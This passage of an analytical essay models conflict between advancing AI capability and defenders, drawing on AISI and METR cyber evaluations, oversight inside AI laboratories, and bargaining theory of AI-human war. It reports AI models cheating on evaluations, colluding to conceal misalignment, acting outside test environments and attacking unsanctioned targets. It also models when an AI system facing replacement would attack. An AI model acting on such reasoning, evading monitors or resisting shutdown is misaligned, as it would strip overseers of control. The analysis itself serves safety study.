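The two sides balance when C is 0.6 and P is about 1.61, but the balance is unstable. From some starting points, prevention wins and the attacker's capability shrinks, while from others prevention runs out and capability grows without limit. A line separates these two groups of starting points, so two races that start almost identically can end in opposite ways.

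A reversal at this tipping point can be slow. Near the balance point, a race that starts slightly off the dividing line moves away from it slowly at first, with the distance doubling about every four periods. Nobody has measured the rates for real attackers, so a period could be weeks or years. The tipping point is sharp because of feedback between the two sides, not because of the steepness of a contest success function.

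Nagaraj and Lee also derive a threshold for detection, which has to keep pace with the attacker's capability. In their example, with a discount rate of 10% per period, keeping up has a total discounted cost of 5 units if the attacker's capability does not grow, 8 if it grows at 3.75% per period, and 50 if it grows at 9%. A defender with a fixed budget of 8 can therefore keep up only if growth is 3.75% or less. A larger budget would raise that limit, but no budget is enough once the attacker's growth rate reaches the discount rate.

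In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on conflict between advanced AI systems, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein measure everything in time. An AI system that gets ahead can attack a later one as soon as both exist, or even before the later one is ready to act. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag time + defence time

The lag is how many days the defending system is behind the attacker. The outcome changes in a step, because an attack always succeeds if it is ready just before the defence and always fails if it is ready just after. In one example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the attacker wins by a day. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence 75. The lag is still 51 days, so the defence is ready after 126 days and the defender wins.

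By the same arithmetic, the defender is worse off when AI speeds up both attack and defence. If both take half as long but the lag stays at 51 days, the attacker is ready after 50 days and the defender after 76. Equal improvement therefore helps whichever side is ahead unless the lag also shrinks.

If we are unsure how long each stage takes, the step in the attacker's chance of winning becomes an S-shaped curve. Suppose the times are normally distributed, with the attack averaging 30 days and the defence 3, and with standard deviations of 3 days for the attack, 3 for the lag and 1 for the defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that an average lag of 15 days gives the attacker a 0.3% chance. By the same method, the attacker's chance rises from 10% to 90% as the average lag grows from about 21 to 33 days. If the spread in these times reflects only our ignorance, the curve shows how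 uncertain our forecast is, and the contest itself is still all-or-nothing.

The model assumes one round of conflict, no bargaining, and a defence that works perfectly once it is ready. It could describe a trusted AI system that has to secure computers before a hostile one attacks them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves think a conflict between AI systems and humanity would be more like a conventional war, and that contest success functions would describe it better.

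## How AI attack skill and human cyber defence have changed

Whether defenders can keep up depends on how fast each side improves, and computer security has the best records of both sides' progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023 with two kinds of test. In narrow tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single self-contained system, and in cyber ranges it has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network.

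### How fast attack skill has grown

AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each narrow task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, that length doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was eight months. Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

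Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then far exceeded both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, managed 16-minute tasks at 80% reliability. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that would have risen to about 45 minutes by April. Instead, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest model of its time at hacking, so the comparison exaggerates the jump, but attack skill has clearly grown less smoothly than premise 1 assumes. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

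For these results, AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a cap it uses to keep results comparable over the years. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length for them.

The ranges are harder. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used during the attack, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore get stronger by spending more on computing power, without waiting for a better model. By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5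 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and a long chain of steps makes progress look more abrupt than it is. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to get each one right 93.1% of the time to have a 10% chance of finishing, and 99.7% of the time to have a 90% chance. Moving from 10% to 90% would require its failure rate per step to fall about 21-fold, which is a rise of 3.1 in the log-odds of success at each step. An attack with only one step would require a rise of 4.39, so the chain mostly delays success and shortens the move from 10% to 90% by less than a third.

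Competitions compare AI agents directly with people, though again no one is defending. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, a 2026 study, ran 12 combinations of models and agent software on the challenges from a human contest. The best combination, which used Sonnet 4.5, would have placed second among the human teams, after about four hours of running time and $95 in fees. The same software scored 4,900 points with Sonnet 4.5 and 1,100 with the older Haiku 3.5.

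### From task lengths to steepness

METR's time horizons are the best available data for estimating how strongly an AI system's success depends on its ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies it to newer models. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and security tasks, or estimates how long they would take. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. In the notation of contests, the curve is

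log-odds of success = m × ln(H / T)

where T is how long the task takes a person and H is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the ratio form, with H as the attacker's strength and T as the defender's.

METR publishes the task lengths for 50% and 80% success, which together determine m. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. If the 80% length is a fifth of the 50% length, then 5^m = 4, so m = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. Raising the chance of success on a task of fixed length from 10% to 90% then requires a 164-fold increase in H, or about seven doublings.

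Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026, including a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. The last three columns follow from them:

| Model | 50% length | 80% length | Steepness m | Doublings from 10% to 90% | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.77 | 8.2 | 35 months |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.83 | 7.7 | 33 months |
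| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.59 | 10.7 | 45 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.96 | 6.6 | 28 months |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.75 | 8.4 | 36 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.80 | 7.9 | 33 months |

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% length runs from 5 to 61 hours, so its m could easily be the same as the other models', even though it looks like an outlier.

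The 50% and 80% lengths have grown at very similar rates, so m has stayed about the same while the models improved enormously. This is some evidence for the ratio form, because if only the difference between H and T mattered, the 80% length would have become a larger fraction of the 50% length as both grew.

An m of about 0.8 is shallow, and almost the same as the figure for head counts in battles. It may be shallow for the same reason, since tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. For example, METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If m were 0.86 for each task, mixed results would have been much more common.

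*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) similarly argues that the shape of these curves has two possible explanations. An agent may become less likely to fail per minute as a task goes on, as some researchers have inferred, or the risk may stay constant within each task but differ between tasks. Only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between them.

GPT-5's results allow a rough estimate for a single task, assuming that the difficulty of tasks of a given length follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that each task had six runs. To produce the split into thirds, each task's own curve must be about three times as steep as the combined one, with an m of about 2.6. Going from 10% to 90% on that task would then take about 2.4 doublings, or ten months instead of the combined curve's 31. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed bell curve, but it is hard to explain the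 split without individual task curves that are steeper than the combined one.

The steep curve matters to a company that wants to know when AI systems will be able to break into its own network. A government watching thousands of different networks would see the shallow curve. Successful attacks would become more common over several years as one kind of target after another became vulnerable.

AISI's success rates provide a check independent of METR's curve. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks and about 93% of those one level below, with a budget of 50 million tokens. No model could solve any expert-level task before April 2025. The success rate therefore rose from below 10% to 73% in about a year, and at that pace a rise from 10% to 90% would take at most 17 months. That falls between the two estimates from METR's data. Part of the rise probably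 came from larger token budgets, and AISI has few expert-level tasks.

Extending these curves much further is risky. Taken literally, Mythos Preview's curve implies a 10% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 270 hours, but METR regards results above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

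Cheating is a bigger problem than the shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden shortcuts. Its 50% length was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about 19 months of progress at the recent rate. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

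Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring general ability, but less clearly so when measuring attack skill, because a real attacker who gets in by a route the defender never considered has still succeeded. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in METR's update of 20 November 2026 that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### What happens when someone defends

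In a task of fixed length, the defence is completely fixed, because nobody watches the network, notices an alarm, disconnects a machine or changes a password partway through. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and AISI says its results do not show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems. It is adding active defences to new ranges.

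One experiment did put AI on both sides. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between two teams of AI agents. Each team received an identical computer with security flaws. One of its agents had 15 minutes to protect that computer while another tried to break into the opponent's. Every agent used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. That makes 46 attacks and 46 defences:

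| Result | Number out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence looks much easier than attack if a single repair counts as success, and the difference is statistically significant. The difference disappears if defenders must also keep their services running, as any real company must. Under the strictest definition of success, defenders succeeded less often than attackers, but there were so few matches that this difference could be due to chance.

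The strictest definition oddly counts a defence as a failure if the defender repaired nothing, even when nobody broke in. Judged simply by whether the attacker got in, defenders won 33 of the 46 contests, or 72%. This is the figure to use in a contest success function. It implies odds of about 2.5 to 1 in the defender's favour when both sides use the same model, though with only 46 contests the true odds could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.4 to 1 and 4.8 to 1.

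The rules gave defenders some of that advantage. Defenders started with full control of their computer, while attackers knew only its address and had just 15 minutes to break in. The two sides were also always equally capable, so the matches can't be used to measure how steeply outcomes depend on relative strength. Repeating them with a stronger model on only one side would measure this directly, and would be a better guide to real attacks than tests on any undefended range.

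Defenders also did some of the damage themselves, or at least failed to prevent it. Data captured by an attacker decided only three of the 11 matches that had a winner, and service uptime decided the other eight. An organisation that uses AI to repair flaws quickly therefore takes on a risk that attackers don't face, since a hasty repair can stop the business as effectively as an intruder can.

### Organisations that patch slowly

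Many organisations still lack basic cyber defences. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, distinguishes "leading-edge" organisations, such as the largest technology companies, from "trailing-edge" ones that run old software, understaff their security teams and install updates late. It cites a 2025 UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

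Weak defences of this kind have been a fairly sensible risk. Murphy and Stone argue that attackers lacked skilled people, not vulnerable targets, so a small firm with little worth stealing could expect to be left alone, however weak its defences. AI makes attacks cheaper, so poorer targets become worth attacking. For these firms, the first effect of better AI may be more attacks, which they already had a poor chance of stopping.

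The other threat is faster attacks. Murphy and Stone cite a 2017 study that found it took about three weeks on average to turn a known flaw into a working attack. If an attacker starts work on the day an update reveals the flaw, a firm that installs updates within two weeks is safe with a week to spare. If the attacker's time halves to ten or eleven days, the same firm is exposed for several days after every important update, even though it installs updates as quickly as before. Murphy and Stone conclude that these organisations will need to repair flaws faster than even the best defenders do today.

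Intruders now steal data much sooner after breaking in. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, a 2026 review, cites figures from the security company Palo Alto Networks that put the average time from break-in to data theft at nine days in 2021 and about two in 2024, a halving roughly every 17 months. AI probably explains little of the fall, because most of it came before AI agents could do much hacking. A defender who takes three days to notice an intruder would usually have done so before the data theft in 2021 but after it in 2024. In a simulation by Palo Alto Networks, AI agents completed an entire ransomware attack in about 25 minutes.

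Evidence of AI use in real attacks has also grown. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites AI companies' security analyses indicating that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in their operations. This evidence does not show how much more often those attacks succeed.

Defenders have a short head start because the most capable hacking models have all been closed, so people can use them only through the developer, which can monitor users and ban them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without such controls, reach similar capability later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Open-weight models can also be far cheaper. One attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus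 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, a delay of four to seven months means that the closed models handle tasks about two to three times as long. This head start gives real protection to organisations that can search their software with a new model and fix what it finds within a few months. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in the widely used database software SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and had it repaired before the affected version was released. AISI says that cyber defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, and in July it described using such models to look for errors in the set-up of its own research platform. The head start is much less useful to a firm that takes months to install an update written by someone else.

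### Oversight inside AI laboratories

The defenders in AI laboratories are the people and tools that check what the laboratories' own AI systems do. They face faster growth in AI attack skill than anyone else, because they work with new models first and those models now speed up research on the next ones.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of that speed-up, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. If task lengths also grew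 twice as fast, the 31 months it takes to go from 10% to 90% at an m of 0.86 would shrink to about 16.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites Anthropic's securities filing, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and interprets METR's evidence as showing that it already has. METR was more cautious in its review of Anthropic's August risk report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

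If AI doubles a laboratory's output and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share they can check halves, unless AI does more of the checking, as it already does for OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI also monitors its internal use of AI extensively and has caught real misbehaviour by doing so. According to METR, the incidents OpenAI shared about GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

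METR found this somewhat reassuring, since a company that catches clumsy deception would probably also notice a systematic attempt to gain power. But it added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. That worry now applies to GPT-6 Astra. On a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Later that month, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

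Tests themselves need guarding as well, since AISI and AI developers disclosed during 2026 that agents undergoing tests had acted outside the test environment.

### Which defenders are close to fixed

Trailing-edge organisations come closest to the fixed defence of premise 2. The UK figures cover a single year, so they show that these organisations' defences are weak, but not that they never improve. Murphy and Stone report that such firms tend to invest heavily only after a successful attack, which is better evidence for a fixed defence. A one-off improvement of this kind makes the reversal happen later but no more gradually.

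Large technology companies keep improving their defences because they have the newest models, the staff to act on what those models find, and constant attacks to respond to. For them, the relevant comparison is between how fast AI attack skill grows and how fast their defences improve. The experiment with equal models on both sides suggests that these companies start with an advantage.

Laboratories rely on both AI monitors and people for oversight. The monitors improve with each generation of models, but the hours people can spend on checking do not increase. If Engels and colleagues are right that general ability adds little to an overseer's skill at finding deliberately planted faults in code, better models alone won't make up for the shortage of human checking time.

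Even the slowest firms benefit from security work done by their suppliers. Anyone who uses an Apple phone or runs a service on Google's infrastructure gets some of those companies' protections without having to install or understand them. That work doesn't improve old and custom-built software that only its owner can repair.

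## How the choice to fight, wait or settle affects the outcome

The calculations so far mostly assume that both sides fight at full strength. In practice, each side decides how much of its strength to use, and whether and when to start a fight. These decisions can make the outcome of a shallow contest appear to change abruptly with relative strength, or prevent a steep contest from happening at all.

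### Giving up when less is at stake

In Hirshleifer's 1989 analysis, each side chooses its effort to maximise its expected winnings minus that effort, measured in the same units as the prize. In the difference form, another unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning, p, by about k × p × (1 − p). This increase is largest at parity, where it equals k/4, so a side can benefit from effort only if it values the prize at more than 4/k. If k = 0.04 and both sides value the prize at 100 or less, then neither makes any effort.

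If one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the first side adds effort until another unit would cost more than it is worth, at about 66 units. The second side makes no effort, because for it no unit is worth more than it costs. The first side then has a 93% chance of winning. This outcome, called one-sided submission, is an equilibrium, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

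The ratio form never produces this result. Any effort beats none, so if the second side gave up, the first would exert as little effort as possible. The second could then overtake it with almost no effort, so it would no longer want to give up. With the same stakes and m = 1, the first side's effort is 64 and the second's is 16, and the second wins 20% of the time.

*A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) completes the analysis of the difference form by letting each side randomise its effort. Ewerhart calls the range between submission and open war insurgency. In this range, the stronger side commits a fixed effort, while the weaker side usually stays inactive and occasionally attacks in force. Ratio-form contests can also have equilibria of this kind, so the ratio form rules out submission only when neither side randomises.

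In Ewerhart's model, lowering the cost of effort has the same effect as raising the value of the prize. In the example with stakes of 400 and 100, the weaker side always submits until its costs fall by about 27%. If they fall by a third, the stronger side commits about 79 units, and the weaker side does nothing about four times in five. The rest of the time, the weaker side attacks with about 112 units and wins 79% of those attacks. If AI steadily lowered the cost of attacking, a defender could go from seeing no attacks to facing occasional, very dangerous ones.

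### Fighting again with the winnings

A side that wins resources can use them in the next fight. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) studies rivals who divide their resources between production and fighting. They can coexist only if steepness is low enough and each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. In a later paper on the macrotechnology of conflict, Hirshleifer concludes that each success makes further success more likely, so one side will probably come to dominate unless steepness is relatively low.

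In a simple model, two sides divide all resources according to the ratio form in each round, then both put the same fraction of their shares into the next fight. This raises the ratio of their shares to the power m every round, so a lead grows if m is above 1 and shrinks if m is below 1. For example, a split of 55 to 45 becomes 96 to 4 after four rounds if m is 2, but moves back towards equality if m is 0.5.

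If m is below 1 and the attacker instead puts f times as large a fraction of its share into fighting as the defender does, the attacker's share settles at f^(m/(1 − m)) times the defender's. With f = 2, the attacker ends up with two thirds of the resources if m is 0.5, and 94% if m is 0.8. If m is 1 or more, there is no stable division. Even when m is below 1, the loser's share may be too small to live on. The model also assumes that neither side has income from outside the contest. Such income would help a losing side recover.

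*The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) finds that groups can coexist even when m is above 1 if their members decide separately how hard to fight, because each member then has a reason to let the others do the fighting. Copies of a single AI system with a shared goal might not hold back, so Hirshleifer's model may fit them better than Hausken's.

### When an AI system would attack

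Suppose an AI system values its present situation at s, on a scale where victory is worth 1 and defeat 0. It attacks only if its chance of winning exceeds s, so it switches suddenly from waiting to attacking even if that chance rises slowly. For example, if m = 1 and the system's strength doubles every six months against a fixed defence, its chance of winning takes 38 months to rise from 10% to 90%. If s is 0.9, people would see no attack during those 38 months.

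A patient system might wait even longer if it expects to grow stronger, or expects to have successors that share its goals. If it discounts the future at a rate r per year, it does better to wait as long as its chance of winning, p, rises by more than r × (p − s) per year. With s = 0.5, a discount rate of 10% and the same growth in strength, the system waits until its chance of winning is about 97% if m is 1 and 99% if m is 3. Patience can therefore prevent the early failures that a shallow contest would otherwise produce.

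An AI system has much less to lose by attacking if it expects people to replace it with one that has different goals. If its present situation is worth 0.5 but it has only a one-in-ten chance of keeping that situation, s falls to 0.05. It would then attack with any chance of success above 5%, even when it would probably fail.

Steepness determines how long such weak attempts could serve as a warning. In the following example, a new AI system appears every six months, twice as strong as the last. Each system with at least a 10% chance of success tries once before people replace it. The defence stays fixed, and the first system to try has exactly a 10% chance.

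| Steepness m | Time from a 10% to a 50% chance | Average number of failures before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 months | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6 months | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2 months | 0.9 |

At m = 10, there might be no warning, because a system with a 0.1% chance of winning would not try, and the next system could have an even chance. If AI systems differ in how much they value their present situation, those with the least to lose will attack first. Mistakes would also help the defender, since an overconfident system might attack too early.

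### Disagreement about who would win

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so each could do better by agreeing to a deal. The political scientist James Fearon set out this bargaining theory of war in 1995. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, reason strategically and have goals that conflict with people's.

Let p be the AI side's chance of winning and d the fraction of all resources that a war would destroy. If they fight, the AI side can expect p × (1 − d) of the resources and humanity (1 − p) × (1 − d). Both prefer to war any deal that gives the AI side more than p × (1 − d) but less than p × (1 − d) + d. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, these deals give the AI side between 40% and 60% of the resources.

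There may be no such deal if the two sides disagree about p. This happens when the AI side's estimate of its own chance exceeds humanity's estimate of that chance by more than d / (1 − d), or 25 percentage points in this example. When outcomes depend steeply on relative strength, a small disagreement about strength becomes a large disagreement about the outcome. Suppose the AI side puts its chance at 62.5% and people put it at 37.5%. At m = 1, this gap requires the AI side to think its relative strength is 2.8 times what people think it is. The factor falls to 1.4 at m = 3 and 1.1 at m = 10.

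Goldstein expects large disagreements. Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, and there has been no war between AI systems and people to learn from. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently, or bluff. Some people may not believe that AI systems can be real adversaries, so they would see no reason to bargain with them.

These are good reasons to expect both sides to be uncertain, but two uncertain sides can still agree on the odds. Disagreement about strength is also most harmful when the sides are nearly equal. If both sides think that the same one is far ahead, they will predict similar odds even if their estimates of strength differ widely.

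### Promises that a stronger side could break

Even if both sides agree about the odds today, people may not trust an AI system to keep a deal once it is stronger. Goldstein argues that this could lead to preventive war, in which the declining side attacks while it still has a good chance. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor is one of Goldstein's examples. Humanity would be the declining side in a conflict with AI, though the AI side might foresee the attack and strike first.

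The formulas for steepness and growth show how quickly power can shift. Under the ratio form with compound growth, the AI side's chance of winning rises at a rate of m × (gA − gD) × p × (1 − p). The product p × (1 − p) is at most one quarter, which it reaches at parity, so

fastest shift = m × (gA − gD) / 4

per unit of time. If the attacker's strength doubles every six months against a fixed defence, this is about 3 percentage points a month at m = 1, 9 at m = 3 and 29 at m = 10.

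A shift in relative strength leads to war if it is large enough compared with the losses from fighting. Suppose that the two sides renegotiate at regular intervals and that most of what they are bargaining over lies in the future. Even if the AI side concedes everything until the next negotiation, it can then demand at least what it could expect from fighting. Humanity therefore does better by fighting now if the AI side's chance of winning will rise by more than d / (1 − d) before the next deal. With d = 0.2, this threshold is again 25 percentage points.

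| Steepness m | Largest rise in one month | Largest rise in six months | Largest rise in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 points | 17 points | 33 points |
| 3 | 9 points | 48 points | 78 points |
| 10 | 28 points | 94 points | almost 100 points |

At m = 3, monthly deals could keep the peace, but deals every six months might not. At m = 10, even monthly deals might fail. Goldstein cites Fearon's 1996 argument that rational sides can usually keep reaching bargains as power shifts continuously, and concludes that sudden jumps in AI capability are among the most dangerous changes. Judging by the table, smooth growth could be just as dangerous if outcomes depend steeply on relative strength and negotiations are slow.

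How much a war would destroy matters as much as how fast power shifts. If war would destroy half of everything, the threshold is 100 points, so no shift could justify a preventive war. Goldstein argues that a war with AI would be hard to limit, because AI systems may have no cities or civilians that people could agree to spare in return for the safety of their own. In this model, that makes peace easier to maintain, because a more destructive war widens the range of acceptable deals. People have the strongest case for acting early against an AI system that few people depend on, because switching it off destroys very little.

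Some deals would change the balance of power between people and AI systems. An AI system that is allowed to improve itself a little becomes a little stronger and can demand more next time, while one that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker. Goldstein therefore expects compromise on self-improvement and off-switches to be unusually difficult.

### The case for settlement and trade

Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with people, which would give both sides more to lose from war. If trade added 30% to the resources available in peacetime, and war ended it, the threshold for preventive war in the example would rise from 25 to 62.5 percentage points. Six-monthly deals would then be enough at m = 3. Goldstein also proposes measuring AI capabilities better, which would reduce disagreement, and limiting how fast they grow, which would slow the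 shift in power.

A deal is possible even if the two sides want completely incompatible things. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that rational agents would prefer a lottery weighted by their strengths to a destructive fight. An AI system with a 30% chance of winning a fight could instead accept a lottery with a 30% chance of getting its way, and nothing would be destroyed. The essay notes that this fails if the sides cannot bargain, cannot get reliable information about each other, or value each other's losses for their own sake, though it considers such spite far-fetched.

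A settlement does not protect the defender from a reversal, because its terms depend on who would win a fight. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) finds that fighting strength affects which peaceful divisions the two sides will accept. If fighting would destroy 20% of what is at stake (d = 0.2), the smallest share the AI side would accept rises from 8% to 72% as its chance of winning rises from 10% to 90%. If the contest is steep, people could lose most of what they have within months without any fighting. The paper also finds that evolution can favour players who reject peaceful divisions that ordinary self-interested players would accept.

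Bargaining also works less well when one side is far stronger. Goldstein excludes AI systems dramatically more powerful than people, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap widens, just as a person loses almost nothing by stepping on an ant-hill. Trade has a similar weakness, since it protects people only while they have something that AI systems want and cannot get more easily by force.

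Long time horizons can also lead to open conflict instead of a settlement, according to the survey *Economics of Conflict*. One reason is that a victory today can save the winner from arming against the same rival in every later year. A patient AI system might therefore wait longer before it attacks and still be less willing to settle permanently.

### Races between developers

Steepness also affects how much effort developers put into safety, which is part of the human defence. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each state chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its performance in the race is its capability minus that level. The difference form converts the two performances into each state's chance of winning. The winner deploys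 the technology, and the winner's safety level is the probability that this does not cause a disaster for both states.

Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between the two states. If both states know that they are equally capable, these payoffs imply that each chooses

safety = 2 / (k × η)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With an enmity of 0.9, both states choose full safety at k = 2. At k = 3 they choose 0.74, which leaves a 26% chance of disaster, and at k = 6 they choose 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance. In a steep race, giving up a little safety buys a large increase in the chance of winning, and both states give it up even though neither gains an advantage.

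When states know they are far apart in capability, the leader acts more safely. In the limit of infinite steepness, with the same enmity, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one that is 0.9 ahead chooses full safety. Publishing information about capabilities therefore calms races between unequal states but intensifies races between equal ones. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, the second effect makes public information riskier than private information only if k is above about 6, the steepness at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. The safest case is when states do not know even their own capability.

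The risk is higher if the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. When neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, counting both states' safety levels equally lowers the safety level to as little as 55% of what it would be if only the winner's counted. This happens because each state alone bears the disadvantage of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. This version of the model may fit AI better, because developers that are behind also build and test powerful systems.

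Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be steeper when a new technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers then know more about how effort turns into success. AI progress would fit this description if it came mainly from enlarging known designs. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 it was much clearer how to build a bomb. The United States greatly increased its spending and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

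The example is consistent with the model but weak evidence for it. The United States had entered the war by 1942, which gave it a strong reason to hurry however steep the race was. Publishing results also differs from spending on safety, and before the test the project's scientists did calculate that ignition was very unlikely.
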